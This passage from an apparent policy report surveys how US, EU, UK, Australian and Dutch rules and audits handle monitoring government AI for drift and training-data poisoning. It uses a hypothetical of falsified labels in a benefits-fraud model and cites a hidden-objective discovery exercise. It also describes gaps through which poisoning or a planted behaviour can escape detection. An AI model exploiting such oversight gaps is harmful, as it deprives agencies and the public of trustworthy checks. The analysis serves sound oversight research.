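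The data summary can also miss manipulation. The agency could accurately describe how it collected and prepared 30,000 investigated claims without discovering that the accomplice had falsified fifty labels. OMB lists manipulation of AI among the risks to manage, and gives the example of someone deliberately causing a model to misclassify an input. But its definition of those risks excludes the security of training data, which agencies have to handle under their ordinary security rules. Both teams can therefore miss poisoning, because the security team checks who had access to the file and the AI team describes what the file is for.

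An agency must also reassess its AI after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as an update or change in conditions that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An agency can't tell whether a model's annual retraining meets this definition without measuring the retrained model's performance.

OMB's companion memorandum on procurement requires contracts to let agencies regularly monitor an AI system's performance, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

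### Waivers and exemptions

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. An agency must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply, with several exceptions.

A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt if the officer has approved them, although OMB sets no maximum length. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices.

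The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since let its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, under a directive that took effect in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that these waivers can't override governmentwide policy, so OMB's monitoring requirement still applies. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the new waivers need no independent review and never expire. Waivers under OMB's policy need yearly renewal, but the official who grants them also renews them.

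The definition of "high-impact" may matter more than any waiver, because a use that falls outside it is exempt from all the minimum practices. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies on how to apply the definition to job applications. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that OPM generally doesn't consider AI a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record. If officials simply approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact.

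This distinction is reasonable in principle, but it depends on what staff do every day. Officials who read every application in the first month may only skim the AI's summaries by the sixth, and the use would then become high-impact without any change to the software. An agency would have to monitor its staff's habits to notice the shift.

OPM's advice covers only hiring. If the benefits agency borrowed the reasoning, it might argue that the claims model isn't high-impact because an investigator examines each flagged claim and reaches an independent finding. But investigators examine only the 10,000 claims at the top of the list. Nobody investigates the other 190,000, solely because the model gave them low scores. OMB's account of AI risks includes cases like these, in which a system "silently declines to take an action".

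### What agencies reported at the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies in April 2026 what they had done. Their answers and public inventories varied widely:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed nine compliance fields for each of 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or returned them to development |
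| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring procedures as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and hadn't met all the requirements for its one remaining deployed high-impact use |
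| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory and didn't reply |

Reclassification isn't necessarily evasion, since an assistant that drafts emails probably isn't a principal basis for any decision or action. Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration, so they had more than the deadline's 365 days to prepare.

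The agencies wrote these entries themselves. A completed monitoring field doesn't show which measure an agency uses, what baseline it compares the results with, or whether anyone acts on an alarm.

### Security guidance from the Pentagon and NIST

The Defense Department's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which DoD (2025) published in July, covers AI systems that the department operates or that contractors operate for it. DoD describes the contents as guidance and best practices. Each part of the department may choose how to apply them, and existing systems don't have to meet them retroactively. But every DoD system, with or without AI, must still pass a security assessment and receive authorisation.

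DoD lists poisoned datasets among the threats in acquiring AI. It recommends documenting the origins and reliability of data, checking the integrity of models, and testing that they perform "within accepted parameters". It also advises teams, as few security guides do, to retest a model after fixing security flaws in the machines that run it, because a fix can change how the model works.

But the guide sets no performance expectations, which DoD deliberately leaves to a separate Responsible AI Toolkit and to each system's owner. The guide's main defences for training data are the usual infrastructure controls, which would not have stopped the accomplice's edits.

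DoD has newer contract language on the accuracy of language models. It implements OMB's policy that models should be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice of a suspected violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. This gives the department a remedy once somebody notices a false answer, but the department is still responsible for finding false answers.

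NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, to AI (project page: *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2025). Each adaptation, called an overlay, selects the controls that suit a particular use and explains how to apply them. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026, before preparing the public draft, it asked for comments by 13 February on an annotated outline of an overlay for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI (NIST, 2026).

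The predictive overlay is the one that would suit the claims model, but NIST intends organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. The overlay is also meant to secure the system, so an agency could adopt all of it and still need a separate way to check whether low-scoring claims are honest.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most explicit legal duties on both poisoning and drift. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Its main duties for these systems are:

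- **Data quality (Article 10).** Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The developer must also manage how it collects, labels and cleans the data and record where they came from.
- **Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** The system must perform consistently throughout its life. Where appropriate, it must include measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. If it keeps learning after release, the developer must limit the risk that biased outputs become its next training data.
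- **Monitoring after release (Articles 26 and 72).** The developer must systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The organisation using the system must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and report serious problems.

An agency that built its own claims model would have both sets of monitoring duties. Article 10 is also stricter than the US data summary, because the agency would have to make the data as free of errors as possible, not just describe them. But the Act sets no detection rate for poisoning and no sample size for checking accuracy, leaving such details largely to technical standards.

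The EU postponed these duties partly because those standards were late. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. A European agency running a high-risk model today therefore has none of these duties, although data protection law already requires it to keep personal data accurate.

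The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Data protection and equality law apply to AI as they do to other systems, and central government departments must publish records of certain algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. DWP's description of its Universal Credit advances model is one of these records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025.

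The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, also from January 2025, advises operators to analyse their logs to confirm that a model still produces the desired outputs. It lists data drift and data poisoning as possible causes of unexpected behaviour. The code is more specific on this point than the binding US memorandum.

| Document | Status | Evidence it calls for |
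|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 | Binding on most US agencies | Data quality, performance tests and monitoring for change, with no set method or accuracy |
| DoD guide | Advice within a binding security process | Mainly system security, with some records of data origins and test results |
| NIST overlays | Optional, and an outline in January 2026 | System security |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but postponed | Data quality, accuracy over time and defences against poisoning |
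| UK cyber security code | Voluntary | System security, and logs that show whether outputs are still as intended |

The joint guidance from Australia and its partners, which includes the rule on abrupt and gradual changes, is also advice.

### Why the duties are hard to carry out

An agency that wants to comply has little agreed practice to follow. Rao and colleagues gathered evidence of this for NIST in 2025. Their workshops in April and May involved experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from industry and universities. They also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments into types of monitoring and types of problem.

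When participants discussed whether a system still works as intended, they mostly knew what they wanted to measure and asked how to measure it. They were less sure what to measure for legal compliance. These difficulties complicate a requirement like OMB's, which specifies the changes an agency must detect but leaves the method open.

The barriers to monitoring performance were closely connected:

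- **Drift.** The review cites work by Dolin and colleagues that treats detecting changes in the data as one of the first problems after deployment. Participants also asked what happens to drift monitoring when an organisation reacts quickly to each result. If the benefits agency adjusted its model after every alarm, each new reading would reflect its own corrections as well as changes among claimants.
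- **Baselines.** Some participants didn't know whether anyone had recorded a system's performance at the start. They also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review, and said it was unclear what to do after an anomaly.
- **Labels.** Dolin and colleagues describe true labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Some effects appear only after long tracking, which requires extra records from the beginning.

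Agencies may also lack access to training data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. OMB lets an agency without such access test a vendor's service from outside, which is practical but much less likely to find a planted behaviour.

Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. If managers judged the benefits agency by its hit rate, staff could keep it high by investigating only the most obvious fraud. Other participants complained that approval for a field study can take months, even when the study is exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

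NIST announced the findings in March 2026 in *New Report*. The report's open questions include how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing.

### What US auditors found

A February 2024 audit by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that DHS had not documented the sources of the data used to develop an AI cybersecurity tool or assessed whether those data were reliable. The tool looked for personal information in reports of cyber threats before DHS shared them. DHS's inventory listed a second use of AI for cybersecurity, but it turned out not to be AI. GAO compared DHS's management of the tool with 11 practices from GAO's own framework for accountable AI. DHS had fully followed four and partly followed five, including some on performance and monitoring. It had not followed the two on data sources and reliability.

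Without these two practices, DHS would have struggled to trace a wrong answer to a bad source. The department agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. The audit covered only one tool, so it doesn't show how common the problem is across government.

In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that the department's health service allowed staff to use two general-purpose AI chat tools in patient care, but had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inspector general published this as a preliminary finding because of the possible danger to patients. A tool can leave an important diagnosis out of a summary without causing a technical error, and if nobody collects reports of such omissions, the service can't tell whether they are becoming more common.

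Three months later, the department told FedScoop that it had complied with OMB's requirements. Both accounts can be true, because the department may have acted in the meantime or may not list the chat tools as high-impact.

GAO also reported that the IRS paused validation of the AI models that help choose its research audits, which shows that an agency can know what to check and still not check it.

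In March 2026, GAO also recommended that OMB give agencies across the government examples of AI privacy risks and further guidance, including on evaluating models that contain sensitive information. A GAO director said in MeriTalk's *GAO Official* that OMB hadn't replied by 28 July and that the government lacks guidance on how to audit a model for privacy. This gap matters for monitoring accuracy too, because accuracy checks also rely on personal records.

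GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), a technology assessment, examines how attackers and defenders use AI, based on literature, interviews and a meeting of experts. It doesn't audit agencies' monitoring of their models, but two of its 16 policy options apply here. One is to validate the output of AI security tools before and during deployment. The other is to keep a simple rule-based or manual alternative ready in case an AI system fails or gives results inconsistent with its purpose. GAO presents these as choices for policymakers, so no agency has to adopt them.

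### Audits in Australia and the Netherlands

The Australian National Audit Office reported in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) that the tax office had 43 AI models in operation in May 2024. The auditors rated its arrangements for designing, deploying and monitoring them as only partly effective. The tax office hadn't completed its own data ethics assessments for 74% of the models. It agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations.

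The Netherlands Court of Audit has examined individual systems more closely. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) checked each algorithm against a framework covering the model, its data, governance, privacy, ethics and ordinary IT controls. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses ranging from poor control over performance to a risk of unauthorised access. The framework assesses security and model quality separately, so an algorithm can't pass just by having good access controls.

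The police were among the organisations with several failures. They used an algorithm to predict where and when crime was likely, but hadn't checked it for bias. Feedback loops are a known risk in such systems, so a serious error could have gone unnoticed.

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 Dutch government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems, many of them still experiments. For about a third of the systems already in use, the organisations didn't know whether the AI was performing as expected.
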